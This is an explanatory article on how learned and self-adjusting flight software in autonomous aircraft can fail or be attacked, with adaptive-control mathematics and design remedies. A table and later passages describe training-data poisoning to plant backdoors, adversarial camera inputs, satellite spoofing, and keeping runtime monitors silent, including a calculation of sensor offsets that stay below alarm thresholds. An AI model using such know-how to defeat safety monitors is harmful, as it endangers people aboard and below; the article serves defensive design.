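# Faults and attacks in the learning components of autonomous aircraft, and how designers contain them

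## Where learning sits in an autonomous aircraft, and how it can go wrong

An autonomous aircraft is one whose computers make and carry out flight decisions that a pilot would otherwise make. Some fly with nobody on board, others carry a safety pilot who watches, and several companies hope to carry paying passengers across cities. Most of the software on such an aircraft is conventional, which means engineers wrote down what it should do and then tested the code against that description. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data. The usual example is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. For example, a training program can adjust the parameters over thousands of labelled runway photographs until the network's output reliably marks the runway.

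Passenger service is still some way off. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), no electric vertical-take-off air taxi held a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration on 1 December 2026. Test flying is further along. In late August the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's autonomous cargo aircraft in Louisiana with nobody aboard, and Joby sent an autonomous Cessna Caravan across the United States, supervised by an operator on the ground. Joby said the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Autonomous flight doesn't require learning, since ordinary code can fly a Caravan between airports. An aircraft can also carry a learned component that has no authority over the controls. The safety risk from a learned component depends on where it sits in the aircraft and what its output can affect.

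### One flight, from camera to rotor

An air taxi is flying from a rooftop pad to an airport fifteen kilometres away. Its software first has to turn camera images, radar returns and other raw measurements into objects, such as a runway, a crane or another aircraft. Conventional systems avoid much of this problem by using radio. An airliner that lands automatically follows a radio beam from the ground, and collision-avoidance equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The pilot looks out for everything else. Learning is attractive for recognising objects because it is very hard to write rules by hand for what a runway looks like in low sun. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing guide, worked out with the company Daedalean, among the use cases in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. *Realizing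 the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, names obstacle avoidance as another early candidate.

The next stage estimates the aircraft's position, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the position from accelerometer and gyroscope readings, compares the prediction with a satellite fix, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. Engineers call that difference the residual and also use it to detect faults, since a large residual often means that a sensor is faulty. A learned component might supply a second position estimate from camera images where tall buildings block the satellite signals, and its errors would then reach every later stage.

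Once the software has the aircraft's position, it chooses a route and keeps clear of other traffic. Sarathy and colleagues describe route planning on most available drones as static or rigid. To avoid collisions, airliners carry TCAS, a system that follows written rules but is still complex. The National Academies' *Advancing Aerial Mobility* (2020) cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for TCAS and notes that engineers still find and fix problems in it after many years of service.

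Much research applies learning to this stage. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) describes the use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust air-taxi speeds as a significant area of research. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), each small drone follows a predefined route and changes only its speed to try to stay at least 100 metres from the others horizontally. The learned policy, the rule that turns observations into an action, uses the drone's own position, heading, speed, remaining distance and previous action. It also uses what neighbouring drones broadcast about themselves over Remote ID, a radio message that carries identity and position. The policy sends a speed target within set limits to the flight control system rather than controlling the motors directly. Because the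 policy uses neighbours' broadcasts, an error in one drone's satellite-derived position becomes an input to the decisions of every drone nearby.

A designer can also keep aircraft separated without a trained policy. In *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols*, Murthy and colleagues (2025) managed the crossings of flight corridors with methods that computer networks and operating systems use to share a resource. In their simulations, separation violations fell to zero, although the protocol lengthened flights as traffic grew. When some aircraft ignored the protocol, separation was no longer guaranteed, but the results were still much better than with no protocol. Conventional coordination therefore also depends on neighbouring aircraft behaving as the designer assumed.

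The last stage is the inner control loop. Many times a second, it compares the aircraft's actual attitude with the commanded one and sets the speed of each rotor. A conventional controller multiplies the error by gains, numbers that engineers chose before the flight, often with a table of different gains for different airspeeds. Sarathy and colleagues give two examples of what learning might do instead. Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley worked on a rotorcraft that refines its vertical-descent control in real time, using computed sets of states from which a safe path exists, so nobody knows the final control law before take-off. Evangelos Theodorou's group at Georgia Tech used neural networks to model how the vehicle responds, inside a controller that repeatedly simulates a short stretch of the future and picks the best command. That controller has no explicit control law to inspect. A wrong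 output does harm fastest at this stage because it goes straight to the motors.

### Parameters that stay put and parameters that move

A fixed network is a learned component whose parameters do not change after installation. With in-flight learning, the component's parameters change in response to data it receives during the flight. EASA calls the first case offline learning and the second online learning.

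Engineers can test a fixed network for months and know that the same network will fly, because on a sound computer it gives the same output for the same input. Its typical fault is a gap in the training data. If every training photograph shows a dry runway, the network still produces an answer for a snow-covered one, and may do so with high confidence. EASA distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from randomness such as sensor noise, which more training data will not remove. A component that learns in flight is subject to both kinds of uncertainty, and its parameters also change with everything that happens during the flight, including any period when a sensor reads wrong. Two aircraft that are identical at takeoff can therefore land with different parameters, and so in effect with different software.

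Adaptive controllers and reinforcement learning are easy to confuse because both adjust numbers in response to results. An adaptive controller starts from an engineer's model of the aircraft. If a rotor loses a fifth of its thrust, the aircraft rolls less than the model predicts, and an update rule changes the gains, or the model, until prediction and response agree again. The rule itself stays fixed during flight, and because it is a known equation, mathematicians can analyse it.

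Reinforcement learning usually does its work before the aircraft leaves the ground. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, set out the standard form. At each step the learning program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward r. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

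where γ, typically a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. For a separation policy, the simulator might subtract points for each close pass and a few for each minute of delay. Here a fault can enter with no bug in the code at all. If the designer sets the penalty for delay too high, training will produce a policy that accepts close passes to save time, and it will have solved exactly the problem it was given.

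The designer normally freezes a reinforcement-learning policy once training ends, so an aircraft that flies on one may learn nothing in flight. An adaptive controller keeps changing from take-off to landing, even if no one ever trained it on data. Some experimental designs combine the two by putting a neural network inside an adaptive controller. Regulators have taken the simpler cases first. EASA left reinforcement learning out of Issue 02 and added it in a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August 2026.

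### Faults, failures and attacks

A fault is an unintended defect or disturbance, such as a mislabelled photograph, a flipped bit in memory or ice on a sensor, that can make a component behave wrongly. A fault may lead to a failure, which EASA defines as an occurrence after which a part can no longer function as intended. EASA's definition covers both loss of function and malfunction. Malfunctions are the harder problem for learned components because they are less noticeable than a dead camera. A network that places the runway forty metres too far to the left still produces well-formed output.

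The attack surface is the points where someone can deliberately influence the system. Faults also enter at many of these points, but the same protection will not necessarily work against both. Aviation has traditionally relied on redundancy, and a simple calculation shows where it stops working.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flight computer has a one in ten thousand chance, p, of giving a wrong output in a given hour. With three computers and a majority vote, the system goes wrong only if at least two are wrong together. If they fail independently, the probability is 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a hundred million. Now suppose that a tenth of each computer's failures have a cause that affects all three at once. That adds p/10, or one in a hundred thousand, which is more than three hundred times the probability calculated for independent failures. With three copies of the same network,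 nearly all failures may be shared. The copies have the same gap in their training, so they make the same error on the snow-covered runway and the vote does not catch it.

The National Academies report distinguishes hardware, which fails with some probability, from software, which almost always executes the instructions it has. Redundancy is a good protection against computer hardware failures. When designers duplicate a learned function, EASA asks them to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. Training the copies separately helps only partly, because two networks trained on the same photographs can both fail on cases missing from those photographs.

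Attacks also invalidate the arithmetic, because p describes how often something happens by chance and an attacker can cause it deliberately. Someone who has found an input that defeats the network can present it to all three copies on the same approach, at a time they choose. North Carolina A&T's *TC2*, a university research effort on securing air-taxi systems, treats conventional fault-tolerant control as not directly applicable to malicious attacks for similar reasons, and points in particular to attacks that also deceive the monitoring system. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) makes the more general point that a safety argument holds only for the faults and threats it assumed.

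The table lists the main points of entry. Each row pairs something that can happen by accident with something a person could do there.

| Entry point | Accidental fault | Deliberate interference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No images of snow, or wrong labels on some images | Poisoning: an insider or outside supplier corrupts the data, perhaps to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off |
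| Stored parameters | Radiation or a worn memory chip flips a bit | Someone with access to maintenance or update systems replaces or alters the file |
| Processor | Heat or competing tasks delay the result past its deadline | Malicious code elsewhere on the computer takes up processing time or alters results |
| Sensor input | Glare, ice, or a scene unlike anything in training | Spoofing of the satellite receiver, or an adversarial input such as a crafted pattern in the camera's view |
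| Data link | Dropped or late messages | Forged traffic reports, or jamming |
| In-flight update rule | A biased sensor slowly pulls the parameters the wrong way | An attacker feeds in data that steer the parameters over many minutes |
| Monitor | Its alarm threshold is too loose, or it relies on the same faulty sensor as the component it checks | False readings keep it silent, or trigger it when nothing is wrong |

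Some of these attacks happen long before take-off. As an example of poisoning, EASA describes a training set with many helicopter images labelled "aircraft", and notes that attackers may instead compromise an open-source library the developers used. Topcu and colleagues find the same weakness in autonomous systems generally, which inherit flaws from a long supply chain that their makers do not control.

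An attack on sensor input exploits instability in the network. A network f is stable if inputs x and x′ that differ by less than some small δ always give outputs that differ by less than some small ε. An adversarial input is an x′ close to x for which f(x′) is far from f(x). Random sensor noise may not produce such an input for years, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. EASA gives the example of images projected onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an obstacle. It also lists the "oracle" attack, in which someone sends a model many inputs and studies the outputs to prepare a worse attack later. This is probably easier against a drone that anyone can buy than against an air taxi in a locked hangar.

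Of the other rows, people outside the field tend to overlook the processor row. Traditional flight software runs at regular intervals and takes nearly the same time on each run. Sarathy and colleagues explain that learned components can need far more computation, sometimes on separate accelerator chips, and at irregular moments. A steering command that was correct when computed can be wrong if it arrives half a second late. The monitor row matters because many designs use a monitor to watch the learned component and hand control to a simpler, trusted controller while the aircraft can still recover, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. These designs place so much trust in the monitor that a fault or an attack there may do more harm than one in the network it watches.

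### Why designers want learning on board anyway

Perception relies on learning because there is no good conventional way to recognise objects in ordinary camera images. Learning in flight is more contested. The argument for it is that an aircraft may meet events its designers did not anticipate.

A conventional controller relies on assumptions about how the aircraft responds to each command. A bird strike that bends a rotor blade makes some of these assumptions false, and a gust around a tower block may do the same. If a multirotor aircraft loses a rotor, the commands that used to keep it level make it roll. Engineers can prepare for failures they foresee, for example with a separate set of gains for each lost rotor, but they cannot do this for every combination of partial damage, load and wind. A controller that estimates the aircraft's new behaviour from the last few seconds of flight does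 not need engineers to foresee each combination.

The committee in the National Academies report accepts a version of this argument. It would first encode the established emergency procedures, which engineers can check with existing and emerging methods, and it sees a need for real-time learning when no procedure fits. It concedes that no one can guarantee a correct response in those cases, from a pilot or a machine, but holds that learning and acting gives a better chance of survival than shutting down. That seems right, but a simple backup controller that does not learn and only gets the aircraft onto the ground is a stronger alternative than shutting down, and for moderate damage it may well do better than learning. The ability to learn also adds risk on the thousands of flights where nothing breaks, because the update rule is one more thing that a bad sensor or an attacker can corrupt.

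### What can count as evidence

Answering such questions takes several kinds of evidence, each with different limits. Mathematical analysis can show that an adaptive controller's error stays within a bound for every disturbance of a stated type, but the result doesn't cover other types. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies that a fixed network meets a requirement for every input in a defined region, which is stronger evidence than any number of tests. But someone has to state the requirement and the region in numbers, and nobody knows how to do that for a region such as "every picture of a runway".

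Accident investigations cover real events, including ones no one had thought to test for. But there are few of them, and each accident tends to have several causes. Some of the better-documented cases involve road vehicles, though their lessons may not fully apply to aircraft because a car can often stop at the roadside. Flight tests try the controller in real air, but only for a small number of hours, in conditions the test team chose, and usually with some means of taking over.

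Simulation makes up for the small numbers because it can run an attack against a traffic policy thousands of times in an afternoon. But as the committee in the National Academies report points out, it covers only what its builders thought of; self-driving cars went through billions of simulated cases and still had accidents on real roads. Physical experiments with false signals or corrupted memory show that an attack works on actual hardware, but they rarely show that an attacker could carry it out from a distance against a moving aircraft.

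Trials of protective designs measure how well a monitor or backup handles the faults the experimenters injected, but an attacker who has studied the monitor will choose different ones. Regulatory documents state what an authority requires or plans to require. They don't establish whether a particular aircraft meets those requirements, and for most of these aircraft no authority has yet decided.

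## Mathematical analysis of controllers that adjust themselves in flight

The properties that mathematicians can prove about an adaptive controller depend on their assumptions about the aircraft and its sensors. Even a controller with a single adjustable gain shows how much these assumptions matter.

### A controller with one adjustable gain

Let x be the angle, in degrees, between an aircraft's nose and level flight, and suppose it changes according to

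x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u is the controller's command and a is a fixed number that the designer does not know. If a is positive, the aircraft is unstable by itself and any small deviation grows. The controller reads a measurement y and applies u = −ky, where k is the gain. With a perfect sensor, y equals x and the equation becomes x′ = (a − k)x, so the deviation dies away whenever k is larger than a. Since the designer doesn't know a, the controller raises the gain for as long as it measures an error:

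k′ = γy²

This equation is the update law, and the constant γ sets how fast the controller adapts.

The standard proof that this works uses a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The idea is to find a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction, never negative and never rising. Here it is

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

where k* is any fixed number larger than a. The controller never needs k*, which appears only in the proof. Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives

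V′ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

which is never positive. V therefore can't rise above its starting value, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. V can't fall below zero either, which limits the total of x² over the whole flight, and x has to approach zero. The gain rises to some finite value and stays there.

The argument covers every value of a and every starting point, but it doesn't prove that the controller learns a, and in general it won't. Setting k* equal to a in the same algebra shows that the final value of (k − a)² is its starting value plus γ times the square of the initial deviation. The theorem allows for only one disturbance, at the start, but a rough flight has many, and each one raises the gain. If a = 1, γ = 10 and the gain k starts at 2, a gust that knocks the nose one degree off level raises k to 4.3, and three more such gusts raise it to 7.4.

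### How a sensor offset makes the gain drift

The following example is an original calculation, with numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose the sensor reads slightly high, so that y = x + b with b constant. Substituting this into the equation for x gives

y′ = (a − k)y − ab

This is the equation for a perfect sensor with a constant term −ab added, so the controller cannot distinguish a biased sensor from a steady external force using the measurements alone.

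The gain k changes slowly, so y stays close to −ab/(k − a), the value at which y′ is zero. The magnitude of this value shrinks as k rises but never reaches zero, so k never stops rising. Substituting this value into the update law gives k′ = γa²b²/(k − a)², so (k − a)³ grows by 3γa²b² every second.

A high gain can do harm on a real aircraft, though not on an ideal one, because sensing, computing and moving the control surfaces take time. If the whole loop has a delay of 0.2 seconds, each correction is based on an out-of-date error, and a strong enough correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. At the limit of stability, the aircraft oscillates at a steady frequency ω that satisfies k cos(0.2ω) = a and k sin(0.2ω) = ω, where k is the gain. For a = 1, this gives k ≈ 7.2 and a period of about 0.9 seconds.

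With a = 1, b = 0.1, γ = 10 and k starting at 2, (k − a)³ grows by 0.3 a second:

| Time | Gain k | Size of measured error | Size of true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 0.100° | 0.200° |
| 1 minute | 3.7 | 0.037° | 0.137° |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 | 0.022° | 0.122° |
| About 800 seconds | 7.2 | 0.016° | 0.116° |

The flight appears to keep improving for more than thirteen minutes. Then the gain passes its limit and the nose begins to oscillate. The oscillation increases y², which makes the gain rise faster, and this update law cannot lower it.

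Engineers call the slow rise parameter drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this kind of slow instability as a new phenomenon that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not show. The calculation is the same whether the offset comes from a badly calibrated sensor or from someone feeding the sensor a false signal. An alarm set to sound when the measured error exceeds 0.1° would not sound during the drift. Doubling the offset cuts the time to about 200 seconds and halving it extends the time to almost an hour, so an attacker who has a whole flight can use a very small offset.

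Drift also undermines the usual way of judging a flight controller by its gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. Here the margin is 3.6 at the start, and adaptation uses all of it up. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) points out that gain and phase margins do not apply while a controller's parameters are still changing. They become usable once the parameters settle, but Dydek considered the adapting phase more crucial because it coincides with demanding manoeuvres.

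### Persistent excitation

The law k′ = γy² can only raise the gain, but practical designs let parameters rise or fall. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model, an equation for how the aircraft should respond to a command. The error e is the difference between the actual response and the model's. Each adjustable parameter multiplies some signal w, such as the measured pitch rate or the pilot's command, and the update law changes the parameter at a rate proportional to e times w.

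With such a law, the parameters can in principle settle at the correct values, but only if the flight data contain enough information. Suppose the aircraft follows x′ = θ₁x + θ₂u, with both θ₁ and θ₂ unknown. In steady cruise, x and u are constant, so the data give only one equation, θ₁x + θ₂u = 0, which infinitely many pairs of values satisfy. A turn or a climb changes x and u in different proportions and provides the second equation needed to determine both parameters.

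The technical condition is persistent excitation. Collect the signals into a vector w(t). The vector is persistently exciting if there are a time T and a positive number α such that, in every interval of length T and for every unit vector v,

∫ (v·w)² dt ≥ α

The signals must keep varying in every direction along which the parameters could be wrong. If they do and the aircraft is ideal, the parameter errors shrink exponentially. A small disturbance then causes only a small parameter error, because new data keep correcting the estimate. Without this variation, the data leave some combinations of parameters undetermined, and even a tiny disturbance can push the estimates along those combinations for as long as it lasts.

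*Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), a conference paper from Lund University, found that persistent excitation plays a major role when disturbances combine with behaviour missing from the designer's model. An air taxi in smooth cruise provides very little excitation. The controller could add small control movements to learn from, but passengers would feel large ones, and movements at the wrong frequency can cause the instability the designer wants to prevent.

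### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved stability for a family of adaptive controllers. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the aircraft's relative degree, which determines how quickly its response weakens as commands get faster. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when both assumptions fail. Unmodelled dynamics are the parts of a system's behaviour that the designer's equations omit, such as the lag of an actuator or the flexing of a wing.

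Their main example has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

A transfer function describes how strongly and with what lag a system responds at each frequency, represented by the variable s. The controller's design accounts for only the first factor of this system's transfer function. The second factor is a fast, well-damped response that dies out about fifteen times sooner, and many engineers would readily leave it out. The reference model was 3/(s + 3), and the feedback gain started at a magnitude of 0.65. A standard calculation on the transfer function gives a stability limit of about 17 for a fixed gain on the measured output, so the starting gain was far below this limit.

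Rohrs and colleagues found two ways the control loop can become unstable. The first depends on phase, the lag between a command and the response. At 16.1 radians per second the system lags by half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. When the reference command contained a sine wave at that frequency, the output and the parameters grew steadily until the loop became violently unstable. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second, where the lag is 133 degrees, caused no instability.

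The second route to instability is parameter drift, which a disturbance at any frequency can cause. A sine wave added to the measurement appears in both e and w, which the update law multiplies together. The product of two matching sine waves has a positive average, so the parameter keeps moving in one direction. In the simulation with a disturbance of 0.5 at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation while the feedback gain drifted until the loop became unstable. With no command and a constant disturbance of 3.0, the output again settled for a long time before the system became unstable. The constant disturbance had to be larger than the sine wave to act as quickly, because the controller suppresses constant errors well.

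The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, as in the worked example above. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that a smaller disturbance takes longer to cause instability but still does so if it lasts long enough. They also tested a second system with a less damped hidden response and a disturbance of only 0.1. Its parameters drifted more slowly but had less far to drift before the system became unstable, so instability took about the same time to develop.

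They argued from this that the existing algorithms could not be used with confidence, since every physical system has unmodelled dynamics and disturbances. The drift argument is convincing for the algorithms they analysed. Their stronger claim, that instability can result "with high probability", goes beyond the evidence. They chose inputs that would produce instability within a reasonable simulation time, and did not calculate how often such inputs occur. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) republished the work under the same title in a control-engineering journal, the editor noted that it had provoked years of discussion and added a commentary by the Swedish control theorist Karl Åström. Much of the later theory consists of ways to stop the drift.

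### Dead zones, caps and leakage

The usual repairs all change the update law. The table shows the effect of each on the worked example, which has an offset of 0.1°. The settings are illustrative, and the results are again original calculations.

| Change to k′ = γy² | Result with the offset |
|---|---|
| Dead zone: stop adapting while the measured error is below 0.05° | k stops at 3.0 after about 23 seconds |
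| Projection: never let k exceed 5 | k reaches 5 after 210 seconds and stays there |
| Leakage: k′ = γy² − σk, with σ = 0.01 | k settles near 2.9 |
| Leakage in proportion to the error: k′ = γy² − σ\|y\|k, with σ = 0.1 | k settles near 3.7 |

With a dead zone, the controller treats small errors as noise. This works if the designer knows how large the disturbances can be. An offset above about 0.31° would push the gain past 7.2 before the measured error fell below 0.05°, so the dead zone would have no effect. A wider dead zone tolerates larger offsets but makes the controller ignore larger genuine errors.

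Projection keeps each parameter inside a range that the designer fixes in advance. In the one-gain example, this is a cap on k. The designer must know the aircraft well enough to choose the cap. If damage raised a from 1 to 4 and the delay stayed the same, the usable gains would run from 4 to about 5.5, so a cap of 5 would still allow a usable gain, but a more cautious cap of 3 would not. A wide range preserves the ability to adapt to severe damage, but it also increases the harm a false signal can do.

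Sanei and French compared dead zones and projection mathematically for systems with a single state. They judged performance by combining the worst values of the state, the command and the command's rate of change. The dead zone does better if the designer knows a bound on the disturbance but has only a very loose bound on the unknown parameter. This seems a reasonable guide for sensors with a published error specification, but the specification applies only when the sensor is working and no one is spoofing it.

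Projection is simple, but it also supports strong theorems. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used a smooth form of it to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof applies to linear systems whose properties do not change with time and where the controller can measure every state. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, reached a result for the same class of systems. According to the thesis, practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive controllers had been an open problem since the theory was founded in the early 1980s.

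Leakage constantly pulls the gain towards zero, or towards another value the designer prefers. It needs no bound on the disturbance. Its drawback appears in smooth air with a good sensor, where y is almost zero, so only the leakage term remains and the gain decays. The gain takes about 105 seconds to fall from 2.9 to 1, the value of a. Below that, the controller no longer stabilises the aircraft, but the deviation is at first too small to notice. It then grows exponentially until y² is large enough to drive the gain back up.

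This is a burst. If the deviation is still negligible when the gain has fallen to k₀, and the burst is quick compared with the leakage, the deviation peaks at (a − k₀)/√γ. For k₀ = 0.6 the peak is about 0.13°, and the gain rebounds to 1.4, then begins to leak away again. The quieter the flight, the further the gain falls and the larger the burst, up to a maximum of 0.32° with these numbers. If there is no further disturbance, the bursts become smaller, but the deviation settles at 0.03° instead of zero. A deviation of a third of a degree is harmless here, but the same mechanism might be harmful on a less forgiving aircraft.

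Bursts can also occur without leakage. Parameters drift during a quiet period until the loop becomes unstable, and the resulting motion then supplies enough information to correct them. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) analysed several widely known algorithms that do this and suggested ways to avoid it. Espana and Praly (1993) credit Anderson with attributing bursts under random disturbances to a lack of persistently exciting commands. A burst can therefore follow a long period in which every measurement looked normal, and a short flight test might easily end before one occurs.

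Making the leakage proportional to the measured error, as in the last row of the table, avoids the fading, because the leakage stops when the error reaches zero and the gain keeps its value. But small offsets also produce small errors, so the leakage counters them only weakly. With σ = 0.01, the value that worked for ordinary leakage, the gain in the example would move toward 10.5 and become unstable before reaching it. A recent book, *Robust adaptive control*, combines the dead-zone idea with a new method of suppressing disturbances and illustrates it on wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation.

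### L1 adaptive control and its critics

The repairs restrain adaptation, but after sudden damage an aircraft may need to adapt quickly. Suppose that in the one-gain example, without the delay, damage raises a from 1 to 4 while k is 2 and the deviation is 0.1°. The deviation then peaks at 0.64° if γ = 10 and at 6.3° if γ = 0.1. The Lyapunov proof holds in both cases because it shows only that the deviation stays finite and eventually disappears.

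Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois, summarising the US Air Force programmes of the late 1990s and early 2000s, lists high-frequency oscillation in the control signal and less tolerance of delay as drawbacks of fast adaptation. Her slides give Boeing's question as "How fast to adapt to be robust?" Engineers had to find the best adaptation rate by running large numbers of randomised simulations.

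*L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) describes a controller that runs a predictor, a model of the aircraft with the desired behaviour plus an estimate of whatever is unknown. The controller uses the difference between predicted and measured motion to update the estimate very quickly, while projection keeps the estimate within limits. It then computes a command to cancel the estimated unknown part, and a low-pass filter removes rapid changes from that command before it reaches the actuators. Rohrs and colleagues had already rejected filtering the measured output or the error instead as a remedy for drift.

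The method takes its name from the L1 norm, the total area under the absolute value of a system's response to a brief impulse. For a desired response H(s), a filter C(s) and unknown parameters no larger than θmax, the condition for stability is

‖(1 − C(s))H(s)‖ × θmax < 1

where the bars denote the L1 norm. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, from Hovakimyan's group, gives the main contribution as the separation of estimation from control. The group claims that this permits arbitrarily fast adaptation while the tolerated delay stays above some positive value, and that engineers can calculate performance bounds in advance for the whole operation, including the first moments after a change. The bounds measure how closely the aircraft follows an achievable reference system, which still contains the unknown parameters and the filter. They do not promise the ideal response that older designs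 aimed for.

Other specialists dispute how much of this comes from adaptation. Jafari, Ioannou and Rudd (2013), in *What is L1 adaptive control*, objected that filters in adaptive control were not new. They called published comparisons favouring L1 misleading because they did not show which element caused the improvement. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, found that for a simple system with all its states measured, adding the filter gave worse bounds on performance and stability margin than the standard controller. They also warned that very high adaptation rates can cause numerical instability and reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Hovakimyan's group published a detailed rebuttal of these conclusions.

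The one-gain aircraft helps to locate the disagreement. Let the desired behaviour be x′ = −x, and let the filter have bandwidth ω, so that it passes commands slower than about ω radians per second. If adaptation is infinitely fast, the estimate of the unknown part is exactly η = x′ + x − u. The filtered command obeys u′ = −ω(u + η), and substituting for η gives

u′ = −ω(x′ + x)

Integrating this gives u = −ωx − ω∫x dt. This is a standard proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, so it no longer adapts. In this limit, the filter's bandwidth alone determines how the controller behaves.

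A higher bandwidth also lets the controller handle more uncertainty but less delay. With ω = 5, the L1 condition guarantees stability for values of a up to about 2.7, and when a = 1 the loop tolerates a delay of 0.235 seconds. With ω = 20, the guarantee extends to about 10.7, but the tolerated delay falls to 0.074 seconds, so the controller would be unstable with the 0.2-second delay of the earlier example. The L1 framework doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets designers calculate it before flight.

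The two sides' claims are partly compatible. The delay a controller tolerates can shrink as adaptation gets faster and still stay above a positive minimum. The critics' comparison concerns bounds for a simple system, and a worse bound does not imply worse actual behaviour. A designer mainly needs to know whether a well-tuned fixed controller with the same bandwidth would do as well, and for the one-gain aircraft at very high adaptation rates it would. L1 controllers have also flown, and flight results can show how a particular design performs, but only a comparison with and without adaptation can show what the adaptation contributed.

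### A business-jet design from 2026

Current designs tend to combine several of these methods. Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026), in *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, designed a controller for the pitch rate of a Cessna Citation X and tested it in simulation. The controller has three parts. A conventional controller with fixed gains provides basic stability. A recursive least squares algorithm estimates in flight how the aircraft currently responds to its elevator. A neural network with 30 neurons, which also learns in flight, compensates for the remaining errors in that estimate.

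The network's update law includes leakage proportional to the tracking error (last row of the table above). The controller used one set of tuning values for all 64 simulated cruise conditions, which ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 feet at a single weight and balance. The simulated tests included a 40-metre-per-second tailwind gust, moderate turbulence, actuator noise and the loss of half the elevator's effectiveness. Andrianantara and colleagues report that the controller remained stable and settled within 1.9 seconds in all of them. Tracking error fell when they added the estimator to the fixed controller, and fell again when they added the network. Much of the L1 dispute lacks this kind of evidence. They report no test with a faulty sensor.

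Much can depend on details outside the main theorem, such as the settings of the estimator. The estimator keeps a covariance matrix, a measure of the uncertainty in its estimates, and makes larger corrections when the matrix is large. A forgetting factor controls how this matrix changes with time. Many designs set the factor slightly below 1 so that old data count for less. The matrix can then grow in quiet flight, and the next disturbance can make the estimates jump. Andrianantara and colleagues list a value of 1.015. In their equations, that value shrinks the matrix by at least half every second if the estimator runs at each 0.02-second step of the simulation. Learning would therefore fade within seconds unless something reset the matrix.

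The paper gives two incompatible rules for the reset. In the text, it happens when the prediction error exceeds a threshold, but in the printed algorithm it happens when the error is at or below the threshold. The first rule makes the estimator responsive when its predictions fail, while the second would keep it highly sensitive to noise when its predictions are good. The text is probably right, since its rule matches the stated purpose, but a programmer who followed the algorithm would build a different controller from the one described in the text.

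Andrianantara and colleagues support the design with a Lyapunov proof, which has the same structure as the one for the single gain but many more parameters. They take a bound on the network's approximation error from earlier work on robot control. They argue that the estimator's contribution goes to zero "if the estimation is performed correctly", and then leave it out of the final bound on the tracking error. The proof therefore assumes that the estimator works, which is one of the things an engineer would want it to show. The final bound also divides by the fixed controller's transfer function as though it were a single positive number. The simulations are reasonable evidence for the tested conditions, but the proof is too weak to extend their results to other conditions, and the paper's description of the method as certifiable seems premature.

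### What the theorems assume about sensors and disturbances

A theorem that holds for every disturbance below a given size also holds for one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the controller. Testing with random gusts does not provide this guarantee. But the theorem applies only if the attacker's disturbance stays below that size, and designers usually derive the limit from weather records and sensor specifications, which do not restrict what an attacker can do.

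The proofs also rest on demanding assumptions about the aircraft. The results by Matsutani and colleagues and in the MIT thesis require measurements of every state, and a sensor failure can remove one. They also treat the unknown properties of the aircraft as constant. A proof can be restarted with new constants after a rotor breaks, but only if the aircraft survives the transition. The theorem for the one-gain controller holds even if the nose swings through sixty degrees on the way back to level, although a real aircraft would stall long before that.

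The most consequential assumption in most stability theorems is that the measured state is the true one. Theorems that allow for measurement errors generally allow only limited ones. Consider a drone that holds its position with the command u = −ky, where y is the position reported by its satellite receiver and k is 1 per second. If a false signal shifts the reported position by one metre every second, the drone moves the other way, and the measured error settles at one metre. After ten minutes the drone is 599 metres from where it should be, even though the loop passes every stability test applied to y. No change to the update law can correct this, because the law receives only y. The aircraft needs a second measurement that the false signal does not affect.

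## Machine-checked proofs about networks that no longer change

A Lyapunov proof is possible because an update law is a short equation. A neural network with thousands of parameters has no short form, so nobody can analyse it by hand. But if its parameters stay fixed, the network is a finite sequence of arithmetic operations, and neural-network verification uses a computer program to work out what it does over a whole range of inputs at once.

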